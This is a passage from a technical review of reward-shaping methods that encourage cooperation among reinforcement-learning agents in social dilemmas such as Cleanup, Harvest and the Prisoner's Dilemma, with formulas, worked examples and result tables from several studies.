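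Even with the right penalty, the designer must decide how many agents should have it. Hughes and colleagues describe the make-up of the population as an additional parameter to set, with particular care when agents have different roles. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) later found that a mixed population earned the highest collective returns in Cleanup, but found the reverse pattern in a variant of Harvest.

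Finally, the traces contain only rewards that agents have already received, so an agent that happens to find a rich patch incurs the same penalty as one that gets ahead by free-riding. Hughes and colleagues expect this to cause problems in environments where luck plays a large part.

### Altruism and fairness in one reward

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried to combine the benefits of sharing rewards with those of penalising inequality. The paper has the header of a 2022 conference but appeared online in July 2026. For two agents, with w as the prosociality weight, their reward is

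U_i = [(1 − w) · R_i^ρ + w · R_j^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The fairness parameter ρ can be any number up to 1, with a limiting form used at 0. At 1, the formula reduces to the prosocial reward of Peysakhovich and Lerer, which ignores inequality. (Wei and colleagues write that inequality stops mattering at 0, which contradicts their formula.) Lower values make unequal outcomes worth less. If w is 0.5 and the agents receive 16 and 4, the result is 10 when ρ is 1 and 9 when ρ is 0.5, and it approaches 4, the smaller reward, as ρ falls towards minus infinity. If both agents receive 10, the result is 10 for every ρ.

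Wei and colleagues replace the traces of past rewards with each agent's return, the discounted sum of its rewards from the current step onwards, so an action gets credit for the apples it later brings to others. They apply the formula to gains and losses separately when returns are negative, then subtract one result from the other.

Wei and colleagues compared this reward with three others: an agent's own reward, the average of all agents' rewards, and inequity aversion. In their main test, two agents played a harder version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Each method had ten runs of 50,000 episodes. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

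| Reward | Collective return per step | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

The agents with the combined reward collected the most and shared it most equally. In the ordinary version of Cleanup, both of these agents cleaned in six of the ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

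The inequity-averse agents cleaned about as little as selfish ones. According to Wei and colleagues, inequality fell mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner. This does not fit the explanation that a guilt-like agent soon learns to clean to reduce its penalty. However, this test had only two agents, while the original had five.

In Harvest, the combined reward also did best, with a collective return of 0.72 per step. The average reward reached 0.58, the agents' own reward 0.49, and inequity aversion 0.43. This comparison used a single random seed, so it is weaker evidence than the Cleanup result. In another test with five agents, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference. Lowering it to −10 helped but did not fully prevent the harvest from declining during training. Most of the benefit in Harvest therefore seems to come from sharing rewards rather than from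 the preference for equality.

Wei and colleagues did not test whether selfish agents could exploit their agents, since both agents in each pair had the same kind of reward. The Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that this depends on ρ. They used a w of 0.7 in both games, with a ρ of 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting against a defector is worth 1, while cooperating with one is worth 4 × 0.7^(1/ρ), which is about 0.67 if ρ is 0.2 and 2.2 if ρ is 0.6. An agent with the Cleanup setting would therefore defect too, while one with the Harvest setting would cooperate and be exploited.

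The combined reward still depends on the task, since Wei and colleagues searched for good values of w and ρ in each game. When w was very high in Cleanup, equality fell sharply and one agent did most of the cleaning. The agents still need access to each other's rewards, which add noise when an agent has little influence over them. The agents also tended not to punish free riders. Wei and colleagues list the population's make-up as another setting the designer has to choose, and they leave finding the right levels of altruism and fairness automatically to future work.

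## 2018 to 2020: searching for the right fixed preferences

Hughes and colleagues found their inequity weights by grid search, training agents with one combination of values after another and keeping the best. Some of the same researchers soon replaced grid search with simulated evolution. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) computed each agent's shaping term with a very small neural network, called a reward network. The agents learned from the reward this network produced, while evolution selected among the networks on a slower timescale.

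### Fast learning and slow evolution

The reward network takes in the smoothed reward traces of all five players, much like the traces used for inequity aversion. It forms two weighted sums of them, x₁ and x₂, and returns

u = v₁ · max(x₁ + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(x₂ + b₂, 0)

The agent learns from the environment's reward plus u. Evolution can change 14 numbers in total, which are the ten weights inside the sums and v₁, v₂, b₁ and b₂.

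Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents on Cleanup and Harvest, running 500 five-player episodes in parallel. Each agent improved its policy by reinforcement learning. On a slower timescale, population-based training replaced the settings of unsuccessful agents with copies from successful ones and made small random changes, such as moving a reward weight up or down by 0.1. Selection began only after agents had acted for four million steps, so that their scores would be meaningful. These scores counted only the environment's reward.

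This is a borderline case of fixed shaping. The reward stays the same throughout an episode, but an agent that receives a new set of weights keeps learning with an already trained policy instead of starting from scratch.

### Why selection can remove altruism

Suppose an agent that cleans the river gives up the time it needs to pick 10 apples, and its cleaning adds 6 apples to the harvest of each of the five players, including itself. Each cleaner then raises the group's total by 20 apples but ends up with 4 fewer itself. If players are grouped at random, cleaners and free riders have the same number of other cleaners in their groups on average, so free riders average 4 more apples than cleaners. Selection copies the free riders' reward networks, and the preference for cleaning dies out, although a group of five cleaners would do far better than a group of five free riders.

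Wang and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was to rank agents by how cooperative they had recently been and group those of similar rank to play together. In the example, a cleaner among cleaners gains 5 × 6 − 10 = 20 and a free rider among free riders gains nothing, so selection now favours cleaning.

The other was to let the networks evolve separately from the policies. For each episode, the program drew five policies and a single reward network that all five shared. It scored each policy by its own return and the reward network by the group's total return. In the example, a network that makes everyone clean adds 100 to that total, while one that makes everyone free-ride adds 0. Players could still be matched at random.

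| Who plays together | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | none | about 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random players | one per agent | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Players of similar cooperativeness | none | no better than random players without one |
| Players of similar cooperativeness | one per agent | very high in both games |
| Random players | one shared by the group | about as high, and level with inequity aversion |

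Matching had no effect by itself, presumably because agents without a reward network had no inherited preference for it to protect. Matching also requires an accurate measure of cooperation, which the researchers had to supply. In Cleanup, they counted the steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, they used the amount by which an agent's return fell short of the group's average, which would also rate an agent as cooperative if it was merely bad at collecting apples. The shared network needs no such measure, so it is the more useful result for a designer.

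In Cleanup, one of the two outer weights evolved to near 0, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that agents only had to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both outer weights evolved to be large with opposite signs, a combination that can reward moderate picking and discourage fast picking. For example, suppose both sums equal the total of the traces, with v₁ = 1, v₂ = −2, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = −10. A total of 10 then yields a bonus of 10, while a total of 20 yields 20 − 2 × 10 = 0.

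The weights inside the sums tended to be positive, so the networks mostly added rewards together, whereas inequity aversion depends on the differences between rewards. Evolution seems to have matched the performance of the hand-designed penalties with a rather different preference.

The designer no longer picks the weights but still chooses the network's inputs, how it combines them and what counts as success, which here was collective return with no term for equality. Wang and colleagues also assumed that every agent has exact access to everyone's rewards. When they replaced the traces of past rewards with agents' own forecasts of future rewards, results were generally worse and less stable, probably because the forecasts are poor early in training. The search also took a lot of computation, as the weights they analysed came from networks after 150 million training steps.

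### A preference written as an angle

Fourteen evolved numbers are hard to interpret. Social psychologists describe how people like to divide resources with a single angle, called social value orientation. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an experiment with human players, measures it by having people choose among ways of splitting resources with a stranger:

angle = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

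Someone who keeps 80 on average and gives 65 has an angle of arctan(15/30), or about 27°. On this scale, people below about −12° count as competitive, those between −12° and 22° as individualistic, those between 22° and 57° as cooperative, and those above 57° as altruistic.

Kevin McKee and colleagues turned the angle into a reward in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*. Each agent i has a fixed target angle, θ_target, and learns from

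U_i = r_i − w · |θ_target − arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)|

Here w is the weight of the penalty, not the prosociality weight. The rewards inside the arctangent are smoothed over time. If an agent has a reward of 10 and the others average 5, the observed angle is again about 27°. An agent with a target of 45° is 18° away, or 0.32 radians, so with a w of 0.2 it loses 0.064 at that step.

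The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. An agent with a target of 45° incurs no penalty whether everyone has ten apples or everyone has one, so it resembles an inequity-averse agent more than one that shares rewards. An agent with a target of 0° loses reward whenever the others earn anything, unless w is 0, so it isn't quite selfish.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target. In mixed ones, the targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. The table shows average collective returns, and equality on a scale from 0 to 1.

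| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
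| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Groups made up entirely of altruists earned a lot of reward but divided it very unequally. A target of 90° means that all the reward should go to the other agents, but when all five agents have this target, some must still eat the apples. Most of them did the group's work, while a few specialised in collecting the reward. With a target of 75°, the others should average 3.7 times the agent's own reward, so the agent still has some incentive to eat.

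McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and the mixed populations did have significantly higher median returns in both games. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the large gain in Cleanup could come from a less extreme target instead of from the mixing. The two kinds of population share only one mean, 45°, and there the differences are small compared with the variation between populations. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

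There is better evidence that agents acted on their targets. McKee and colleagues observed one mixed population in each game for 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles more often spared the last apple in a patch and stayed further from other agents, which spread the picking across patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more waste and tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view.

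A designer using this method must choose w and the mean and spread of the angles. McKee and colleagues chose w separately for each game by trying values on uniform altruists, and settled on 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup. Apart from those trials, the study used 92 populations per game, or 2,760 agents. The researchers left open how to find the best distribution of angles and suggested evolution as one possibility.

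The method has since become a standard baseline, and Guo and colleagues include it among the algorithms they evaluate. It is less clear how well such agents cope with unfamiliar partners. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes the link between diverse preferences, diverse policies and success with such partners as under-explored.

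### A reward for influence

Evolved rewards and target angles both require agents to know what the others earn. Jaques and colleagues avoided this by rewarding an agent for changing what other agents do. Agent k learns from

r′ = a · r + b · c

where r is the environment's reward, c is the influence reward, and a and b are weights. To calculate c, the agent asks how each other agent would probably have acted if it had done something else:

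c = Σ_j KL[ p(action of j | action of k) ‖ p(action of j) ]

The first probability takes k's actual action into account. The second is an average over all the actions k might have taken, weighted by how likely each one was. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are the same.

Suppose k moves or stands still with equal probability, and its partner heads for the orchard 90% of the time if k moves and 10% of the time if it stands still. On average, the partner heads there half the time. If k moves, its reward is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and it earns the same by standing still. If the partner ignores k, the reward is 0. If k moves 90% of the time, its average reward falls from 0.37 to about 0.15, because its behaviour is more predictable and the partner learns less from it.

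An agent in Cleanup learned to signal this way. It moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. Agents too far away to see the orchard could therefore tell from its movements whether any apples had grown.

In this basic version, influencers had access to the other agents' policies, and agents that received the influence reward could influence only agents that did not receive it. Jaques and colleagues relaxed these requirements in two further versions. In one, agents sent each other symbols through a separate channel and received the influence reward only for these messages. In the other, each agent trained a second network to predict the others' actions and used the predictions to calculate its own influence, so that all agents could learn independently.

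| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Environment only (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with predicted actions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat ordinary A3C in both games, but some of the improvement came from other changes to the agents. Seeing the other agents' actions helped even without the influence reward, as did learning to predict them. The influence reward added a further gain.

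### Why should influence be benign?

The formula does not measure whether influence helps the other agent. In the example, k would earn the same influence reward if its partner were more likely to head for the orchard when k stood still. An agent that fires its fining beam at anyone who approaches an apple also changes what they do. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others non-cooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the environment and on the balance between the two rewards.

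Their best argument that influence is benign applies to messages. The receiver chooses its actions only to earn the environment's reward and can ignore messages, so over time it should respond only to those that help it. Consistent with this, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that others influenced more also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. A sender that misled its partners would lose its influence if they met repeatedly, but might not if they met only once.

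The argument is much weaker for physical actions, because an agent can't ignore a fine or a blocked path. Jaques and colleagues also tested a small environment in which one agent was trapped in a box and another could release it. Ordinary agents never opened the box, whereas influence agents opened it in 88% of episodes. But the most effective way to influence the trapped agent here was to help it, so a box that the other agent could lock would have been a harder test.

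The designer also has more to tune than with inequity aversion. Jaques and colleagues ran a random search over the learning rates, the influence weight and other settings, and reported the best combination with five random seeds. The best influence weight in Cleanup was 0.146 for the basic version, 0.62 with predicted actions and 2.75 for messages, and the best weight for each version was higher in Harvest. They increased the weight gradually during training, on a schedule fixed in advance. Each agent also has to evaluate alternative actions and their effects on the other players as it learns.

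### Preferences drawn at random

According to *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), prosocial rewards such as inequity aversion work well only with strong guarantees that the other agents are altruistic too. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, tried to train agents that cooperate with cooperators and defend themselves against everyone else. The method, RUSP, gives agents new preferences in every episode instead of searching for the best ones.

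At the start of an episode, the program divides the agents at random into groups. Within a group, it draws a number between 0 and 1 for how much each agent cares about itself and about each other member, then rescales each agent's numbers so that they add up to 1. The results form a matrix T, and agent i learns from

r′_i = Σ_j T_ij · r_j

The sum includes the agent's own reward. Suppose agent A draws 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for B, while B draws 0.3 for itself and 0.6 for A. A then puts a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, on B's reward, and B puts a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, on A's.

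Baker used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting and −2 for being exploited. In a single round, an agent does better to cooperate if it puts a weight above 1/3 on its partner's reward. B therefore has a reason to cooperate whatever A does, while A has a reason to defect. With two agents, the program puts them in the same group half the time, and an agent in a shared group draws a weight above 1/3 three times in four. An agent's weight is therefore above 1/3 in three-eighths of all episodes. In the other five-eighths, an agent that knew its weight would do better to defect in a single round.

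But the agents don't know the matrix exactly. Each sees its own noisy copy, along with a measure of how noisy each entry is. The amount of noise differs from agent to agent. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is a friend has to watch what the partner does and respond to it. Because the random draws can include purely selfish agents with no noise, Baker could test the trained agents in the original game, without shaping.

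### Reciprocity without a built-in rule

Agents trained on ordinary rewards learned to defect. Agents trained with RUSP learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Unlike approximate Markov tit-for-tat, RUSP had no programmed rule for punishing defection.

The way Baker added the noise turned out to matter:

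- If both agents saw the same noisy matrix, they learned to defect.
- If they had different noise but the same level of uncertainty, they learned to cooperate but often went on cooperating with a partner that always defected.
- If both the noise and its level differed, they learned the strongest reciprocity.

Occasional games against earlier versions of the agents were also important. In 10% of cases, the program replaced an agent with a randomly chosen past version, which probably exposed the others to a wider range of behaviour.

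In a version with three players, two played each round while the third watched. Baker kept one trained agent out of the game until the last round, when it met a partner whose earlier games it had seen. It usually treated a defector worse than a cooperator, though it had never played against either. Agents trained without noise did not learn this. A harder test required agents to remember an old ally while a third player defected, and the results were far from perfect.

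RUSP also raised the collective return in Cleanup and Harvest to levels that Baker considers competitive with earlier methods, though differences in the learning algorithms ruled out a direct comparison. Noise made no difference in these two games, so random sharing was enough. Baker did not report whether the agents could resist free riders there, so it is unclear whether they learned the reciprocity seen in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

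### Teams that leave someone out

In another game, five agents each chose a partner or sat out. Two agents who chose each other received 2 each. If an agent's choice was not returned, it lost 2 and the agent it had chosen gained 1. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing, while RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode.

The most demanding test, Oasis, was a simulated physical world with three agents and only enough food for two. Agents could eat, move and attack one another. RUSP agents earned more and died less often than selfish ones, but in some settings a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths, because the other two had learned to form a coalition and keep it away from the food.

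Baker still had to choose how to form the groups and draw the weights, how much noise to add, and how often to use past versions. Baker calls the choices about groups, weights and noise "rather arbitrary", but they needed little tuning, and the same scheme worked in several games. The other researchers had searched for new weights for each game. Baker's agents had more to learn, however, because they had to behave under many different preferences instead of one. Training on Oasis took about half a day on eight graphics processors and 2,000 ordinary processors, and a thousand training iterations covered about 3.8 million episodes. Even then, pairs that Baker had assigned to fixed teams controlled the food more reliably than pairs that had to find each other.

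## From 2018: rewards that change while agents learn

Baker gave agents new preferences in every episode but fixed the rules for drawing them before training. From 2018, other researchers adjusted rewards in response to what the agents were learning, so that designers would not have to work out the right bonus, weight or penalty for every game. Devlin and Kudenko had already let potentials change during training. The newer methods change the payoffs themselves, so they can make cooperation an equilibrium where it wasn't one before, which potentials cannot do.

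### A planner that looks one step ahead

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) had a third party set the bonuses. This planner observes two players in a matrix game and pays or fines each one after every round. It tries to maximise the sum of the players' original payoffs.

The planner's payments change what the players learn and therefore how they play later, but not the original payoffs in the current round. A planner that learned by ordinary trial and error would therefore have trouble telling which payments helped. Baumann and colleagues instead had the planner predict each player's next learning step and choose payments that would raise the total of the original payoffs after that step.

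Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and let p₁ and p₂ be the players' probabilities of cooperating. The sum of their expected payoffs is

V = 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂

Cooperating costs a player 1, whatever its partner does. If the planner pays a bonus of b for cooperation and a player adjusts its probability directly, its next step is

Δp = η · (b − 1)

where η is the player's learning rate. With an η of 0.01 and a bonus of 0.5, p falls by 0.005. The bonus looks useless, because cooperation is still declining. But the planner can calculate that a bonus larger by 1 would have made the next p higher by 0.01, and V higher by 0.02 for each player. It therefore keeps raising the bonus, and once b passes 1, the players start learning to cooperate.

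In the experiments, the players began by cooperating 25% of the time and learned for 4,000 episodes. The planner could raise or lower each player's reward by at most 3. Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000 episodes. The table shows how often both players cooperated at the end of each stage, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | R, S, T, P | No planner | With planner | After payments stopped |
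|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3, 2, 3.5, 1 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 0, 2, 1 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in the Stag Hunt, where it was already an equilibrium and the players only needed help to reach it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they went back to defecting. The results in Chicken were between these two and varied widely between runs. The players' total payoff in Chicken stayed close to the maximum of 6, since a defector and a cooperator together earn 5.5.

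The planner's average adjustment to players' rewards shrank over time because it switched from rewarding cooperation to punishing defection. To make cooperation more attractive by 2, it can add 2 to a player's reward for each cooperative move or subtract 2 for each defection. If a player cooperates 25% of the time, the bonus averages 0.5 per round and the penalty 1.5, but at 98% cooperation the bonus averages 1.96 and the penalty only 0.04. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalty must remain in place, but it rarely applies.

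A fixed fine would also rarely be imposed once the players cooperated, so keeping total payments low doesn't require an adaptive planner. The planner's advantage is that it finds a sufficient payment for each game, so the designer doesn't have to set one. Baumann and colleagues compared the planner with having no planner and did not test a fixed bonus or fine.

Their best results also relied on exact knowledge of how the players' behaviour determines their payoffs. When the planner had to estimate this from the rounds it observed, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken. It stayed at 96.0% in the Stag Hunt, but the average payment there rose from 0.45 to 4.89 per round.

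In another version, the planner could only move reward from one player to the other. The result for Chicken hardly changed, at 98.9%, while the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 91.4% and the Stag Hunt to 69.2%. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the planner in Chicken mainly has to stop one player from exploiting the other, which it can do by moving reward from the exploiter to the victim. In the Stag Hunt, it has to make mutual defection less attractive, but it can't reduce both players' rewards because whatever it takes from one goes to the other.

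### Gifts between agents

A planner needs authority over everyone in the game. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) used no planner and let agents reward each other. They rebuilt the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues for ten agents and added a gifting beam alongside the tagging beam. Each gift was worth 1, split equally among all agents within range. The agents were ordinary deep Q-networks and had to learn when a gift was worthwhile.

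Lupu and Precup compared three rules for paying for gifts:

| Rule | Limit on giving | Cost to the giver |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | none | 1 per gift |
| Fixed budget | 40 per episode | none |
| Replenishable budget | 1 for every 2 apples collected | none |

Between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, agents without gifts went through the same collapse that Perolat and colleagues had found. Agents with either kind of budget had a collapse of the same size and length. Agents under the zero-sum rule dipped only briefly and reached their final level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

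Generosity mattered less than skill at tagging. Early in training, agents often act at random, and under the zero-sum rule a random gift lowers the giver's reward by 1 if anyone is in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to avoid these accidental losses by tagging whoever stood in front of them. By the time apples became scarce, they were good enough with the tagging beam to keep the number of harvesters down. During most of the period when the other groups collapsed, they fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts but removed more of their rivals, so their aim must have been better.

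Lupu and Precup also found some evidence of restraint when they disabled both beams and tested the trained agents again without further learning. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone, but they eventually became just as greedy.

Lupu and Precup let the agents choose when to reward one another, but gifting faded under all three rules. An agent does best to accept gifts and give none, and these agents could not tell one another apart, so they could not reserve gifts for those who gave in return. The designer no longer had to set a bonus but had to choose a gifting rule instead, and two of the three rules did not affect the collapse.

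*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses gifts for a narrower purpose. Agents give them only during training, to make cooperation less risky and a good equilibrium more likely. Stopping the gifts later does not matter for that purpose, just as it did not matter in the Stag Hunt when the planner stopped giving extra rewards.

### Learning what to pay

Giving reward to another agent can benefit the giver in the long run even when a Q-learner estimates it as a loss. Suppose an agent gives its partner 2 units of its own reward for pulling a lever that opens a door for the agent. The partner has already pulled the lever when the reward arrives, so the reward can't change that decision. It may make the partner more likely to pull the lever in later episodes, but ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards within one episode, so it counts only the reward the agent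 gave up.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, solved this problem by letting the giver calculate how its payments change the recipient's learning. Their method, LIO, gives each agent an ordinary policy for choosing actions and a separate incentive function, a neural network that decides what to pay the others. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each agent's incentive function takes in the agent's own observation and the others' actions, and sets a payment for each of the others.
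2. Each agent adds the payments it received to its environmental reward and updates its policy.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own environmental return in the new episode, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first one.

The last step uses the chain rule. Let φ be the settings of agent i's incentive function, θ′_j the updated policy of recipient j, and J_i agent i's environmental return in the new episode. Then

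dJ_i/dφ = Σ_j (dθ′_j/dφ) · (dJ_i/dθ′_j)

The first factor is how the rewards affected what the recipient learned. The second is how the recipient's new behaviour affected the giver.

Yang and colleagues worked this out for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −3 for being exploited, 0 for exploiting and −2 for mutual defection. Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 an amount c for cooperating and d for defecting. Cooperating costs agent 2 exactly 1 before payments, so its probability of cooperating, θ, changes to

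θ′ = θ + η · (c − d − 1)

if the game has a single round. Let θ be 0.5, η 0.1, c 0.8 and d 0.2. Agent 2's new probability is 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.46, so it cooperates less than before.

Agent 1 now works out how the payments affected θ′. If c had been larger by 1, θ′ would have been larger by 0.1. Agent 2's cooperation raises agent 1's reward by 2 whatever agent 1 does, from −3 to −1 or from −2 to 0. The gradient for c is therefore 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and for d it is −0.2. With a step size of 0.5, c rises to 0.9 and d falls to 0.1. After two more steps, the difference between the payments is above 1, and agent 2 starts to cooperate more.

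Yang and colleagues proved that two agents who learn this way converge to mutual cooperation. In both the proof and their experiment on this game, the reward an agent gives the other is not subtracted from its own. Subtracting it would not remove the reason to give it, because an agent can secure cooperation worth 2 by giving slightly more than 1.

### Escape Room, Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup

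In Escape Room, a game that Yang and colleagues designed for this problem, an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough others pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or for making any other move before enough agents are at the lever. The best total is 9 with two agents, when one has to pull the lever, and 8 with three agents, when two have to.

Ordinary learners ended up with negative total rewards. When Yang and colleagues gave them extra actions for rewarding one another, the agents sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely between runs. LIO agents came close to the best total with two and three agents. LIO also succeeded in a five-agent version where three agents had to pull the lever.

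In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the results matched the theory, with pairs of LIO agents coming close to mutual cooperation over 20 runs and earning a combined reward near −2 per round. But when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent learned to defect while rewarding its partner for cooperating. The combined reward was near −3, better than the −4 of mutual defection, but the cooperator received −3 from the environment, compared with −2 if both had defected.

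Only the rewards that agents give each other compensate the cooperator, and they may not be enough. Yang and colleagues also tested an Escape Room in which only one agent could use the door and the other could only pull the lever. The first agent learned to reward its partner, an ordinary learner, for pulling the lever. Once the partner had developed the habit and explored less, these rewards no longer had to cover its losses. The partner's average reward stayed below 0, although it could have had 0 by standing still.

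The Cleanup experiments directly compared LIO with fixed shaping. Two agents played on small maps for 50 steps per episode, without fines or tagging. LIO agents divided the work, with one cleaning the river while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. They earned significantly more from the environment than agents with guilt-like inequity aversion, and came close to a pair trained centrally to maximise joint reward. The inequity-averse agents also found apples but competed for them.

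The comparison probably favours LIO somewhat. The inequity-averse agents had a β of 0.05, the value Hughes and colleagues used with five agents. Yang and colleagues tuned learning rates and exploration for each method but list no search over the inequity weights. With their settings, picking an apple that puts an agent further ahead leads to penalties totalling about 0.84, ignoring discounting and the end of the episode. Picking it is still worthwhile, but a slightly higher weight might have changed that.

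The incentive function could also get worse after improving. In Cleanup, an agent first learned to give a larger reward for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. By episode 40,000, it was rewarding misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that its partner had stopped missing by then, so the agent no longer had examples of misses to learn from. More exploration would provide examples, but it would also make agents abandon cooperation more often. A fixed bonus for removing waste would not have this problem.

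### Rewarding agents for exceeding expectations

Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, had agents send each other evaluations instead of payments. After each step, agent k compares what happened with what it expected:

z_k = r_k + γ · max Q_k(o′, u) − Q_k(o, u_k)

Here o and o′ are the agent's observations before and after the step, u_k is the action it took, and the maximum runs over its possible next actions u. The result is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse. Each agent then adds the average evaluation from its peers, multiplied by a fixed weight β, to its own reward. (This β is unrelated to the inequity weight.)

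Each agent trains two deep Q-networks. One learns from the environment's reward alone and produces the evaluations the agent sends to others. The other learns from the adjusted reward and chooses actions. In a pursuit game, agents with a single network did poorly. Hostallero and colleagues suggest that with one network, the evaluations an agent receives bias those it sends, so an early mistake can spread through the group.

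They tested the idea on the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. After training, the row player's rewards were:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3.11 | 0.10 |
| **Defect** | 1.11 | −1.90 |

The evaluations acted as a penalty of about 2.9 for defecting, close to the 3 that the partner loses from a defection. Cooperating is now better by 2 in both columns, the same margin as when each player learns from the sum of both payoffs. With evaluations, unlike with summed payoffs, a partner that receives its usual reward sends a signal near zero, so variation that an agent can predict doesn't add to anyone else's reward. Difference rewards have the same advantage but are harder to design.

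Hostallero and colleagues compared peer evaluation with a fixed prosocial reward in two larger games. In the first, eight agents in a ring passed gems to their neighbours, and every transfer brought an immediate penalty. Agents with peer evaluation did best by a wide margin. Agents that shared immediate rewards got worse after the first quarter of training, because sharing gave the transfer penalties more weight, whereas peer evaluation also includes the later benefit of having the gem.

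In the pursuit game, at least three predators had to surround a prey, and each also had a reason to save energy. When the rewards strongly favoured either catching prey or resting, both groups learned to hunt, though the prosocial agents took longer. This suggests that peer evaluation mainly helps with the timing of rewards. A fixed share can still be enough when agents receive their rewards together at the end.

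Evaluations tended towards zero during training, so the adjusted rewards moved closer to the environment's own. The evaluations stay near zero only if every agent keeps behaving as expected, because a new defection would again surprise the partner. Hostallero and colleagues offer the trend towards zero as evidence that the method stabilises, but they have no proof that it does.

### Adjusting how much agents share

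The prosociality weight that removes a dilemma depends on the dilemma's payoffs. *D3C* (Gemp, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2020) lets agents learn how to mix their rewards during training. The agents use a measure called the price of anarchy, which compares the best total a group could achieve with the total at an equilibrium of selfish players. It is 6/2 = 3 for the Prisoner's Dilemma above and 77/62, or about 1.24, for the eight drivers choosing between two roads. A value of 1 means that selfish behaviour does not harm the group.

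Calculating the price of anarchy normally requires finding both the equilibria and the best outcome. Gemp and colleagues derived an upper bound on it that agents can estimate with little computation as they learn. The agents adjust their mix of rewards to lower this bound. In some cases, the resulting rule resembles win-stay, lose-shift, the principle behind the Pavlov strategy.

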